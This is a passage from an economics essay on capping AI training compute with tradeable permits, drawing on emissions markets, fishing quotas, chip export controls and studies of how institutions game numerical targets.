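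High demand may not have been the only cause. Kolstad and Wolak (2003), in *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices*, found that electricity companies with plants both in the Los Angeles area and elsewhere paid more than other buyers for 2000 and 2001 permits, but not for earlier years' permits. These companies also ran their Los Angeles plants harder than one would expect if they had treated the permit price as a real cost.

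Kolstad and Wolak think the companies used expensive permits to justify higher bids in the electricity market, where one high bid could raise the price of all the electricity they sold. If a company overpaid by $100,000 for permits and raised the price of 50,000 megawatt-hours by $10 each, it would make a net gain of $400,000. The size of the trades fits this explanation, since a company needs only a small purchase to set a high price. The average purchase of permits for 2000 and 2001 fell from 134,000 pounds of emissions in 1998 to 11,900 in 2001. The evidence is indirect, but it shows how a few companies can influence a thinly traded market even when it has hundreds of participants.

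### Fishing quotas and ownership

Fisheries provide a longer record of how ownership changes under tradeable quotas. In an individual transferable quota system, the government sets the total catch for the year, and each holder owns a fixed share of that total and can sell the share. If the total is 1,000 tonnes, a boat owner with a 10% share may catch 100 tonnes. If the stock recovers and the government raises the total to 2,000 tonnes, the same share allows 200 tonnes, so owners have a reason to support low limits while stocks are weak.

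*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) tested whether catch shares protect fish stocks. *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability* (Costello, Lynham and colleagues, 2010) expanded the analysis, covering more than 11,000 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. It found that catch shares prevent collapse and, in some versions of the analysis, reverse it. Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist who did not take part, said in the announcement from UCSB, the lead author's university, that previous studies, including his own, had relied on small samples.

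Costello and colleagues count a fishery as collapsed when its catch falls below a tenth of its recorded peak. Catch is a rough guide to how many fish are left, since it can also fall when the government tightens the limit. They report that later studies both support and challenge their findings.

Trading also tends to move quotas to fewer owners, since the owners of the most profitable boats can buy out the others. In the American fishery for surf clams and ocean quahogs, which adopted tradeable quotas in 1990, the number of boats fell by about half within two years. This can hurt fishing towns, but it need not harm the fish, because catching a tonne of clams reduces the stock by about the same amount whichever company does it. With compute, concentration could increase the danger. Permit holders would also lack the fishing owner's interest in restraint, since their allowance would not grow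 when AI became safer unless the government designed it to.

American law now requires fishery managers who create new quota shares to limit how much of the total one holder may own. A similar rule could reduce the danger in the example of the ten developers. If nobody could hold more than 20% of the permits, the most concentrated outcome would be five runs of two units each, with a total risk of 20 units under the square rule instead of 100. Limiting the size of each run would also reduce the danger. But the five developers would still be racing one another, so a government that thought competition was the greater danger might not want an ownership limit.

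### When the buyers are also rivals

The initial allocation of permits matters more when one firm is large enough to move the price. Hahn (1984) modelled such a firm in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*. If the firm receives fewer permits than it needs, it buys fewer than it would in a competitive market, to keep the price down; if it receives more than it needs, it sells fewer, to keep the price up. It has a reason to influence the price unless it starts with exactly the number of permits it will end up using.

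Suppose a large developer starts with x₀ permits and ends with *x*. Its value from one more permit is B′(x), and the market price *p* rises as it takes more because fewer are left for everyone else. It does best when

B′(x) = p + p′(x)(x − x₀).

The last term is what an extra permit costs the developer by changing the price of all the permits it trades. This term is zero when x = x₀, so the next permit is then worth the same to the large developer as to the others.

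Suppose a cap of 100 permits is split between one large developer and all the smaller developers taken together, and that the next permit is worth 100 − *n* million dollars to a side that already has *n*. The total value is greatest when each side uses 50.

| Permits the large developer starts with | Permits it ends up using | Price of a permit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | $33 million |
| 50 | 50 | $50 million |
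| 100 | 67 | $67 million |

In the first and last rows, the permits' total value falls by about $280 million, or nearly 4%. Economists would count both as failures, but a government worried about large runs may prefer the first to a competitive market, because the large developer gets less compute. An auction, where everyone starts with no permits, would also tend to reduce the large developer's share. Free permits based on past use would avoid both failures if they matched each developer's future needs, but could leave the largest developer with too many if the government was generous.

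The large firm in Hahn's model wants only to save money on permits. The buyers in a compute market would also want to beat one another, and there might be only five to ten of them, compared with nearly 400 in RECLAIM. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) extends the analysis to several large firms that also compete to sell their products. Such a firm may buy a permit to stop a rival from having it.

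Suppose a leading developer would earn $900 million if it alone trained a new model, but it and a rival would earn $300 million each if both trained one. The rival would pay at most $300 million for the permits it needs. The leader would pay up to $600 million to keep the rival from getting them, even if it then left them unused. The leader can outbid the rival because competition would lower their combined profits, with customers getting most of the benefit. A government could forbid developers to hold permits they don't intend to use, but it would have to prove what they intended.

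Unused permits would at least reduce total training if they expired. If the government allowed permits to be banked, a developer that had bought permits for 10²⁷ FLOP in each of five years could use them all on a single run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Making permits expire, as RECLAIM did, would prevent this, but it would also leave companies without a reserve when demand suddenly rose. The Los Angeles power stations had no saved permits in 2000, which made the price spike worse.

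## Whether a cap on compute would stay tight

Ownership limits and expiry dates only matter if permits are scarce. Carbon markets show that a government can easily issue too many permits and take a long time to withdraw them. A fixed cap on compute would also get looser every year, because developers keep finding ways to do more with each FLOP.

### Europe's surplus

The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005 for power stations, steelworks and other large plants. For the first three years, national governments decided how many permits their own plants would get. They did this before anyone had audited figures for the plants' emissions, and many were generous. In spring 2006 the first audited figures showed that plants had emitted less than their permits allowed. The price of a permit, then about €30, fell by half within weeks. Companies could not use these permits after the first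 three years, and by the end of 2007 they were worth a few cents.

The EU set a tighter cap for 2008–12 before the financial crisis. Factories then produced less, subsidised wind and solar power replaced some coal, and companies bought foreign credits that counted as permits. By 2013 they held about two billion unused permits, roughly a year's emissions, and the price had dropped below €5. Better data would have prevented the first surplus, but the second came from a recession that nobody could have predicted from the data.

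The EU responded by postponing the sale of 900 million permits, and in January 2019 it started a "market stability reserve" to do this automatically. Each year the European Commission counts the permits in circulation. If there are more than 833 million, it moves some from auction into the reserve, and if there are fewer than 400 million, it releases some. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* gives the count for 2025 as 1,023,494,202. At that level the rules withdraw the excess over 833 million, or about 190 million permits.

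Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled permits in the reserve above a set limit. *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold* (Kefeli, 2026) reports that more than three billion have been cancelled so far. That is about three times what the covered power stations and factories emitted in 2024, which was 1,033 million tonnes according to *Emissions from energy and industry sectors have fallen by 50% since 2005* (Agence Europe, 2025). A 2023 reform lowered the cap for 2030 from 43% below 2005 emissions to 62% below.

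The price recovered as the surplus shrank. Permits averaged €65 in 2024, according to iason's *ESMA Finds EU Carbon Markets Functioning Smoothly*, which summarises a report by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. The average rose 13% in 2025. ESMA's *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026) reports that the price fell 29% in three months in early 2026, partly because traders disagreed about future rules. The price then recovered. The EU set its carbon charge on imports, which follows the auction price of permits, at €82.32 a tonne for the third quarter of 2026.

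With permits this expensive, industry has pressed for a looser market. In July 2026 the Commission proposed letting companies keep free permits for longer, as CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) reports. It also wanted to stop cancelling permits from the reserve. In October the member states and the European Parliament agreed to keep cancelling them, but only above 700 million permits instead of 400 million, so up to 300 million more could stay in the reserve and return to the market later. In November Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) warned that changes to the reform put the EU's 2040 climate target at risk.

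A compute regulator would find it much harder than an emissions regulator to set the right cap in advance, because compute use grows much faster than emissions ever did. Suppose the regulator sets a cap for five years' time and expects developers' use to double every six months, as it has recently. The cap would be 1,024 times today's use. If use doubled every nine months instead, it would grow only about 100-fold, and the cap would be about ten times too high. The EU's surplus took five years to reach one year's emissions, and that was enough to push the price below €5.

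### How much of the fall the market caused

Emissions covered by the EU Emissions Trading System fell by 2% in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026). Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026), a reprint of a Commission announcement, overstates the system's effect by crediting it with halving these emissions since 2005. In Germany, emissions from energy-intensive industry fell by about 5% in 2025, which the federal environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, attributes mainly to lower production.

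Researchers have estimated the market's own effect by comparing plants or sectors it covered with ones it did not. Bayer and Aklin (2020) found in *The European Union Emissions Trading System Reduced CO2 Emissions Despite Low Prices* that the market prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the total. Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans compared plants in four countries with similar plants outside the market and found that it had cut emissions by about 10% by 2012. Colmer and colleagues estimated a cut of 14 to 16% among French manufacturers.

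These effects are far smaller than a halving, but the studies cover only the period before the price rose, and the market has probably had a larger effect since. The studies also suggest that a cap can have some effect even while permits are cheap, perhaps because companies expect it to tighten. Developers would have less reason to expect a compute cap to tighten if they thought the government would raise it whenever permits became expensive.

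### China's market without a cap

China's carbon market covers more emissions than any other, but it began without a limit on their total. It started trading in 2021 with coal and gas power stations, which receive permits in proportion to the electricity they generate. The IEA's *The Role of China's ETS in Power Sector Decarbonisation* contrasts this with the fixed caps in Europe and California.

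Suppose the government grants a power station 0.8 permits per megawatt-hour, and the station emits 0.85 tonnes per megawatt-hour. If it generates a million megawatt-hours, it emits 850,000 tonnes, receives 800,000 permits and must buy 50,000 more. If it doubles its output, it emits 1.7 million tonnes but must buy only 100,000 permits. LSEG's *H1 2026 China ETS Supply, Demand & Price Update* (2026) forecasts an average permit price of 86.7 yuan for 2026. At that price, each extra megawatt-hour costs the station about 4 yuan in permits, but it would cost about 74 yuan if the number of free permits were fixed. The station therefore has a good reason to burn coal more efficiently but very little reason to cut its output.

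China's carbon market added steel, cement and aluminium in 2024, and for that first year companies in those industries received permits to match their verified emissions. China Briefing's *China Moves Toward Absolute Emissions Cap in Carbon Trading System* says the system has so far been ineffective at encouraging companies to decarbonise, and that no covered industry has a limit on its total permits. S&P Global (2025) reports that some critics have called it a "paper tiger". The inference scheme that would hand out allowances in proportion to a company's own output would also leave total allowances without a limit.

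In August 2025 the Chinese government announced that it would change this. Gas Processing News' *China's carbon market to introduce absolute emissions caps from 2027* (2025) reports that absolute caps will come first to industries with fairly stable emissions, by 2027. By 2030 they will be the basis of the whole national market, with a mixture of free and paid permits. Industries with stable emissions are the easiest to cap, since the government can set a limit near the current level without predicting much. AI would be among the hardest, because its use of compute is far from stable.

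ASPI (2023), the policy institute of the Asia Society, advised China to start with a fairly loose cap and tighten it gradually, because getting started mattered more than where the cap was first set. That is sensible for carbon, where a loose cap does little harm while the government learns how to run the market. A compute cap that started loose would also need tightening every year just to keep it from becoming looser.

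### A FLOP that buys more each year

A FLOP used next year will probably contribute more to a model's ability than one used today, because better model designs, cleaner data and better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less arithmetic. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted next year, by contrast, will trap about as much heat as one emitted today.

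If efficiency multiplies by *g* each year, a fixed cap of *F* allows as much effective training after *t* years as

F × gᵗ

would have allowed at the start. At *g* = 3, a cap allows 9 times as much after two years, and at *g* = 6 it allows 36 times as much. To hold effective training steady, the government would have to cut the cap by a fraction 1 − 1/g every year, which is two-thirds at *g* = 3 and five-sixths at *g* = 6. The EU's 2023 reform, which industry found severe, cuts its cap by a little over 4% of a fixed baseline each year.

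Nobody knows *g* precisely. Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI estimated that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months until 2019. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) fitted a model to more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023, and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the efficiency gain had reached about four times a year.

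| Estimate | Yearly gain | Effective training under a fixed cap after two years | Yearly cut needed to hold it steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 45% |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 8 times | 65% |
| Amodei | 4 times | 16 times | 75% |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 28 times | 81% |

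The government could lower the cap each year to offset expected gains in efficiency, but the range of possible gains is so wide that this might easily make things worse. If it cut the cap by two-thirds a year and efficiency grew sixfold, effective training would still double every year. If efficiency grew only 1.7 times a year, effective training would fall to about a third of its starting level in two years, and developers would complain, with good reason, that the cap was shutting down training they had only agreed to limit.

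Individual cases can also differ greatly from the average. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which beat that model on most of the tests in DeepSeek's own report. Judging by its published size and training data, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is less than a tenth of the Llama figure and a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Part of the improvement came from training V3 on the outputs of another DeepSeek model, so the comparison overstates what better algorithms alone achieved.

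Some evidence suggests that a cap could also slow the growth in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the efficiency gains made between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. They attribute most of the gains to the switch from an older model design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so small models gained much less. If future inventions also help mainly very large runs, a cap on the size of runs would prevent developers from getting their full benefit. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas. But a cap that covered only high-stakes runs would not restrict most experiments, and a high permit price would give developers another reason to use compute more efficiently.

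The EU's reserve would not solve this problem. It works because a loose carbon cap leaves companies with unused permits, which the Commission can count. Under a compute cap, developers might use every permit even as the cap allowed them to build far more capable models, since a FLOP that does more is worth more to them. No permits would go unused and the price might rise, so the market would look tight even though the cap had become very loose. A regulator would need to test the models themselves to detect that the cap had loosened.

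It would also have to act faster than the EU did. About ten years passed between the recession that created the second surplus and the start of the reserve. If efficiency tripled every year for ten years, a fixed cap would allow about 59,000 times as much effective training at the end as at the beginning.

### What a count of training compute leaves out

A developer can also improve a model in ways that a count of training compute misses or records only in part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists four loopholes that other researchers had identified in training thresholds. A developer can fine-tune an existing model (train it a little further), transfer what one model has learned to another, enlarge a model after its first training, or let the finished model use more compute on each question.

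Fine-tuning and similar additions can improve a trained model cheaply. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed methods such as giving a model tools or training it on worked solutions. Most of them improved results on the relevant tests as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. They typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

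Existing rules treat training after the original run in different ways. California's SB 53 counts the compute from the original run together with any the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes. Pistillo and colleagues explain that the bill the governor vetoed in 2024 would instead have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute.

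The EU's rule is reasonable for deciding who should write the safety documents, but it would not work for a cap. If 20 companies each modified the same model using 30% of its original compute, none of them would count as a new provider, although together they would have used six times as much compute as the original developer. Under a cap, the regulator would have to count the compute used in every modification, however small, or accept that some training would go uncounted.

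Another reason reinforcement learning is hard to count is that much of its compute can be inference. The developer has the model attempt problems, which is technically inference, then scores the attempts and trains the model to make successful ones more likely. Producing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters produces ten trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Producing the attempts takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training on the best tenth takes 6 × 10²⁴. A rule that counted only the training, or that exempted all inference, would record less than a quarter of the total.

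The same question arises when a developer trains one model on another's outputs, often called distillation. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts compute used to generate training data, along with initial training and fine-tuning, if it is used before release. It does not count the compute used to train the model that generated the data, which may be by far the largest part. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. That would bring the model under the law but would not determine how many permits the developer needed.

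None of these rules counts the compute a model uses after release, when its developer or a customer may have it work longer on each problem. If training needed expensive permits and inference needed none, developers would have a reason to rely more on inference. The government could cap all compute instead, which would close most of the gaps and remove the advantage of splitting a large run into smaller ones. But it would then charge for every question a customer asked, and it could no longer encourage companies to move chips from research to serving customers, a shift that Lifland and colleagues want.

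Finally, a developer could avoid the cap by training abroad. The EU worries that steelmakers will move abroad to avoid its carbon price, and its charge on imports is meant to make foreign steel bear a similar price. A government could similarly require permits for any AI model sold to its residents, wherever the developer trained it. The EU AI Act already applies to foreign models on the European market. Such a rule would cover developers that need American or European customers, but not a foreign company or government that kept a model for its own use, and that model could be more dangerous.

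### Country allocations and redesigned chips

The closest any government has come to a quota on compute is a US rule on exports of AI chips, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The United States and 18 close allies could have as many chips as they liked, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could have essentially none. Each of the other 120 or so countries would get a fixed allocation for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A country could double its allocation by signing a security agreement with the United States, but no country could sell the part it did not use.

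The rule limited the total performance of the chips a country imported, so a country could not avoid the limit by importing fewer, faster ones. But approved companies had separate, much larger limits, and each buyer could order the equivalent of up to about 1,700 H100s a year without it counting against the country's allocation. Thirty buyers ordering that many could together import more in one year than their country's entire three-year allocation.

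The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, so nobody knows whether the allocations would have held. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The episode mainly shows how much opposition a quota can attract from sellers, and from countries unhappy with their share, before it restricts anyone. An international cap on compute would have to overcome the same opposition and also limit the countries that wrote it.

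The chip controls aimed at China lasted longer, and Nvidia's modified chips show how closely a manufacturer can design to a limit. The October 2022 rules covered chips that were very fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both criteria, so the company made a version called the A800 that calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800, and DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

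A year later the United States replaced the test for communication speed with tests for a chip's total performance and its performance for its size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 for total performance, just under one of the rule's limits, 2,400. The H100 scores more than 15,000. But the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for inference, which the rule did not measure. The government required licences for it in April 2025, then allowed sales again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue.

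*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that the export controls were "mostly successful" in keeping the best chips from spreading, despite some smuggling through third countries. The redesigns do not mean that the controls failed, because a manufacturer that has to sell a slower chip to comply has been slowed down, which was the purpose of the rule. A permit scheme that charged for every FLOP would give developers less reason to stop just below a line than an export threshold does. Christoph's scheme would still have such a line, because it covers only high-stakes runs.

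### When restrictions push developers out of sight

A tight cap might also send developers to places where the government can't see them. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users choose between getting AI through channels a government can monitor, such as a large cloud company, and channels it can't. Users choose partly on cost, so a rule that raises the cost of one channel may steer them as intended, achieve little, or backfire by speeding up the uncontrolled spread of AI.

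Suppose, for example, that a training run costs $10 million on a monitored cloud at home and $14 million on an unmonitored one abroad. If permits add $3 million, the run is still cheaper at home, and only developers who value it at less than $13 million give it up. If permits add $6 million, the run costs $16 million at home, so everyone who still wants to train goes abroad. The higher permit price stops only runs worth less than $14 million, which a $4 million permit would also stop, and the government can no longer monitor the rest.

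Under a cap, the permit price in this example could not stay above $4 million for long, because developers would move to the unmonitored channel until it fell. Official figures would show the industry within its limit while total training exceeded it. The government could tighten the cap further only by making the unmonitored channel more expensive, such as through export controls on chips, or by persuading other countries to monitor their clouds too.

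The gap between the two channels may also shrink as chips get cheaper. If both costs in the example fell by 90%, the run would cost $1 million at home and $1.4 million abroad, and permits could add only $400,000 before developers left. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about controls on dangerous abilities in general. Once a developer has demonstrated an ability, hardware and algorithms improve, knowledge spreads, and more people find the ability worth the cost of acquiring. The government therefore has to watch more people even if it never relaxes a rule.

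The compute needed for a given ability falls to a tenth in about two years if efficiency triples each year, and in about 15 months if it rises sixfold each year. Sytsma thinks export controls and similar measures can delay the spread of an ability but may never contain it permanently. He would use the delay to build defences and to control whatever else a person needs to do harm with an AI model's help, since those things may stay scarce after the models become cheap.

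## How numerical targets are met with easy cases

A fixed cap on compute can loosen without any developer breaking it. A required amount of safety work can also fail without an obvious violation if developers meet it with the easiest work that counts. Researchers have examined how surgeons, teachers, job-training centres and energy companies met numerical targets.

### When only one task counts

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how rewarding one part of a job can make the whole job worse. In its example, a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finished on time, but not whether he took care over the work behind the plaster.

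Suppose the builder is content to work 40 hours a week without a bonus, and will divide them however the homeowner asks. He would want $1 for the first hour beyond that, $2 for the second and so on. If he spends *s* hours on speed and *q* hours on quality, the job is worth √(sq), which is zero if he neglects either. On a fixed wage he spends 20 hours on each, so the job is worth 20. If the homeowner instead pays a bonus of $10 per hour spent on speed, he works ten extra hours. But each hour on quality now costs him $10 in lost bonus, so he spends all 50 on speed and the job is worth nothing. Even a $1 bonus would lead him to spend no time on quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this case is a fixed wage.

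Most people keep doing some unrewarded work, out of pride or habit. For them the model gives a best reward for the counted task of

a = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of another hour on the counted and uncounted tasks. C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much time the worker takes from the uncounted task for each hour added to the counted one. The denominator lowers the reward when the count is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (*r*). C₁₁ measures how quickly counted work gets more tiresome.

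If the count is perfect, the denominator is 1. Suppose an hour on the counted task is worth $10, an hour on the uncounted task is worth $8, and each hour added to the counted task takes half an hour from the uncounted one. The best reward is then $6. If an hour on the uncounted task is worth $24 instead, the best reward is −$2, so the employer should discourage the counted task. More accurate counting therefore doesn't solve the problem. The reward should exceed $10 only if work on one task makes the other easier.

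People who have to meet a target may also pick easy cases, or work only on cases near the pass mark. They may record a case in the most favourable way the rules allow, or report a result that never happened.

### Surgeons who turned away sicker patients

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of risk that are not in the records.

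Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients whose medical records look alike. Eighty have a 2% chance of dying in surgery and 20 have a 10% chance, so 3.6 die on average. If the surgeon turns away the 20, the published death rate falls from 3.6% to 2%, though the surgery is no better. If each of the 20 has a 15% chance of dying without surgery, turning them away causes one more death on average.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this effect among about 1.8 million elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994. Earlier studies had followed only surgery patients, whom surgeons could choose. Surgeons cannot choose who has a heart attack, so the researchers avoided this problem by comparing outcomes for all heart-attack patients in the two states with outcomes elsewhere.

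The measure of illness was the care each patient had received in the previous year. By this measure, patients who had bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4 to 5% healthier as a group, relative to those in other states, while heart-attack patients in general did not. The share of heart-attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and all the extra operations went to healthier patients.

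Sicker patients' chance of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%, and they had more repeat heart attacks. One version of the analysis also found more deaths among them, but another did not. Hospital spending on heart-attack patients rose by 3 to 4%. In a separate survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

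The report cards also did some good. More of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them. Some hospitals with poor results changed how they worked, and by 1992 New York had the lowest adjusted death rate after bypass surgery of any state. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the harm outweighed the benefits, at least in the short run.

### Job-training centres and their easy cases

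From 1982 the US government paid more than 600 local centres to train poor adults under the Job Training Partnership Act. Centres whose trainees did well at finding work could earn up to 20 or 30% on top of their usual budgets. Critics accused them of "cream skimming", which meant enrolling people who would have found work anyway.

*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) reviews the evidence on cream skimming, the practice of favouring applicants with good prospects. In Tennessee, 70.7% of trainees found jobs, and one model predicted that only 61.6% would have done so if eligible people had enrolled at random. Some of that gap arose because people with less schooling were less likely to apply. In Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers instead favoured applicants with poor prospects, apparently because they wanted to help those most in need.

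Heckman and colleagues then asked whether choosing easy cases did any harm. They used an experiment at 16 centres that had randomly admitted some applicants and turned others away. Women in the bottom fifth of earnings gained nothing in the first 18 months, and most of the others gained about the same amount as each other, so the programme lost very little if a centre replaced one woman from this large middle group with another. This estimate assumes that training doesn't change people's earnings rank, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without training.

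The measure itself was a bigger problem than how centres selected applicants. The government wanted to raise earnings over a working life but rewarded centres for jobs and wages soon after training. Heckman and colleagues found that these early results were almost unrelated to later gains, and in some cases negatively related. One reason may be that good training leads some people to study further, which lowers their earnings at first. A centre could therefore have selected applicants fairly and still have earned its bonus for training that did little to raise long-term earnings.

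### Pupils near the pass mark

The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, judged American schools largely by how many pupils passed a test. Suppose the pass mark is 60, an hour of extra teaching raises a pupil's score by one point, and a teacher has 60 hours to spare. The teacher could raise 20 pupils from 57 to 60, or two pupils from 30 to 60. Helping a pupil who already scores 80 adds nothing to the pass rate.

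Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied Chicago, where pupils already took the state test before the law attached serious consequences to it. They compared fifth-graders who took the test in 2002 with earlier fifth-graders who had had similar scores in third grade. Reading and maths scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range, but pupils in roughly the bottom fifth gained nothing. The same pattern had followed a similar reform by the city in 1996.

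In slides on the study, Neal and Schanzenbach quote a press account of someone recalling an instruction to "cross off the kids who would never pass" and those who would pass anyway. The results also suggest that moving the pass mark changes which pupils get attention, so a lower mark would help weaker pupils and somewhat disadvantage stronger ones. The target did raise achievement for many children.

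### Trainees who stayed on the books

The job-training centres also relabelled cases by choosing when to count them. A centre reported whether a trainee had a job on the day it closed her file, which could be weeks after her training ended. Under an earlier programme, some centres had kept unsuccessful trainees' files open for two or three years. The government therefore told centres to close a file once a trainee had gone 90 days without training.

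Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how centres then chose when to close each trainee's file. If a trainee had a job on her last day of training, they tended to close her file at once. If she found one during the next 90 days, they closed it when she started work. If she found none, they waited until the last day allowed. Had centres not been free to choose the date, the employment rate they reported would have been about a fifth lower.

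Centres also chose which year to record their failures in. Suppose a centre needs an employment rate of 64%. It has closed 1,000 files, 650 of them for trainees in work, and 30 unemployed trainees' files are still open. If it closes those 30 files this year, its rate falls from 65% to 63.1% and it loses the bonus. If it waits until next year, it gets the bonus. Centres well above the standard, or too far below to reach it, closed such files early so that they wouldn't lower the next year's rate.

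The training centres that manipulated dates the most produced the smallest gains in trainees' earnings. Courty and Marschke conclude in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004) that the practice harmed the programme's real purpose. The likely reason is that staff spent time tracking files that they could have spent on training. Another possible explanation is that badly run centres were more inclined to manipulate dates.

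In 1990 the government began to replace these measures with ones based on the three months after a file closed. Of the 11 managers who answered this part of Courty and Marschke's survey, nine said their staff had started monitoring people during those months. Some centres paid for childcare or transport, and some pressed employers to keep a trainee until the third month. All the managers said contact stopped after the third month. The new measures made it harder to count a brief job as a success, but they partly just moved the date that centres cared about.

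### Ambulances and the eight-minute mark

British ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compared the four countries of the UK, which enforced the target differently. England gave each service between zero and three stars, publicly named those with none as failing, and put their chief executives' jobs at risk. England met the target, and the other three countries missed it by wide margins.

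Some of England's success was false. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood report that inspectors found "corrected" response times at about a third of English ambulance services. Normally the number of calls falls fairly smoothly as response times get longer, but some services reported a spike just under eight minutes and very few calls just over it. Services could also leave a slow call out of the target by classing it as less urgent, and the share of emergency calls that they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

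In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt used similar oddities to detect cheating in Chicago schools. They looked for classes in which many pupils gave the same unlikely run of answers and scores jumped one year, then fell back the next. They estimated that teachers or other staff cheated in at least 4 to 5% of primary classrooms each year.

The four-hour limit on time in English emergency departments also produced suspicious patterns, but it may have saved lives. Many patients left the department in the last few minutes before the deadline, often because doctors had admitted them to a ward. Critics complained of cheating and lost training time, according to *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care; a review study*. But the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by spring 2004. *Implementing performance improvement in New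 Zealand emergency departments* notes that waits did not improve in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no target like this at the time.

In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Gruber, Hoe and Stoye used that bunching to estimate that the target cut affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and their deaths by 14%, although it also led doctors to admit more patients. They think the shorter waits explain the fall in deaths. Unlike an early job after training, a shorter wait in an emergency department was valuable in itself, so hospitals could distort their decisions to meet the target and still achieve some of its purpose.

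### Light bulbs in the post

None of these targets could be traded. A surgeon who took only healthy patients improved his own figures but could not sell the improvement to a colleague. Suppose ten companies each owe 100 units of useful work, and one of them finds a worthless kind of unit that counts toward the target and costs half as much as a useful one. If units can't be traded, 100 of the 1,000 are worthless. Trading lets that company supply the other nine too, and because buyers tend to choose the cheapest unit that counts, whether or not it does any good, all 1,000 may be worthless.

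Britain's Carbon Emissions Reduction Target shows how buyers look for cheap units. From 2008 to 2012, the programme required large energy suppliers to reduce carbon emissions from households. Suppliers could trade with one another but seldom did, and mostly paid contractors or retailers for whatever earned credit most cheaply. The regulator credited each measure with an assumed lifetime saving. Suppliers earned the credit for a low-energy light bulb when they delivered it, and nobody checked whether the household had installed it.

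Suppliers therefore posted bulbs to people who hadn't asked for them. Over the whole programme they gave away or subsidised about 300 million, or roughly 12 for every household in Britain. As an example with invented figures, suppose a bulb costs £1 to buy and post and earns credit for 40 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while insulating a loft costs £200 and earns credit for four tonnes. Each tonne of credit then costs the supplier £25 with bulbs and £50 with loft insulation. If six in ten bulbs stay in a drawer, each tonne actually saved by bulbs costs £62.50, more than with loft insulation, but the supplier still gets full credit for the bulbs.

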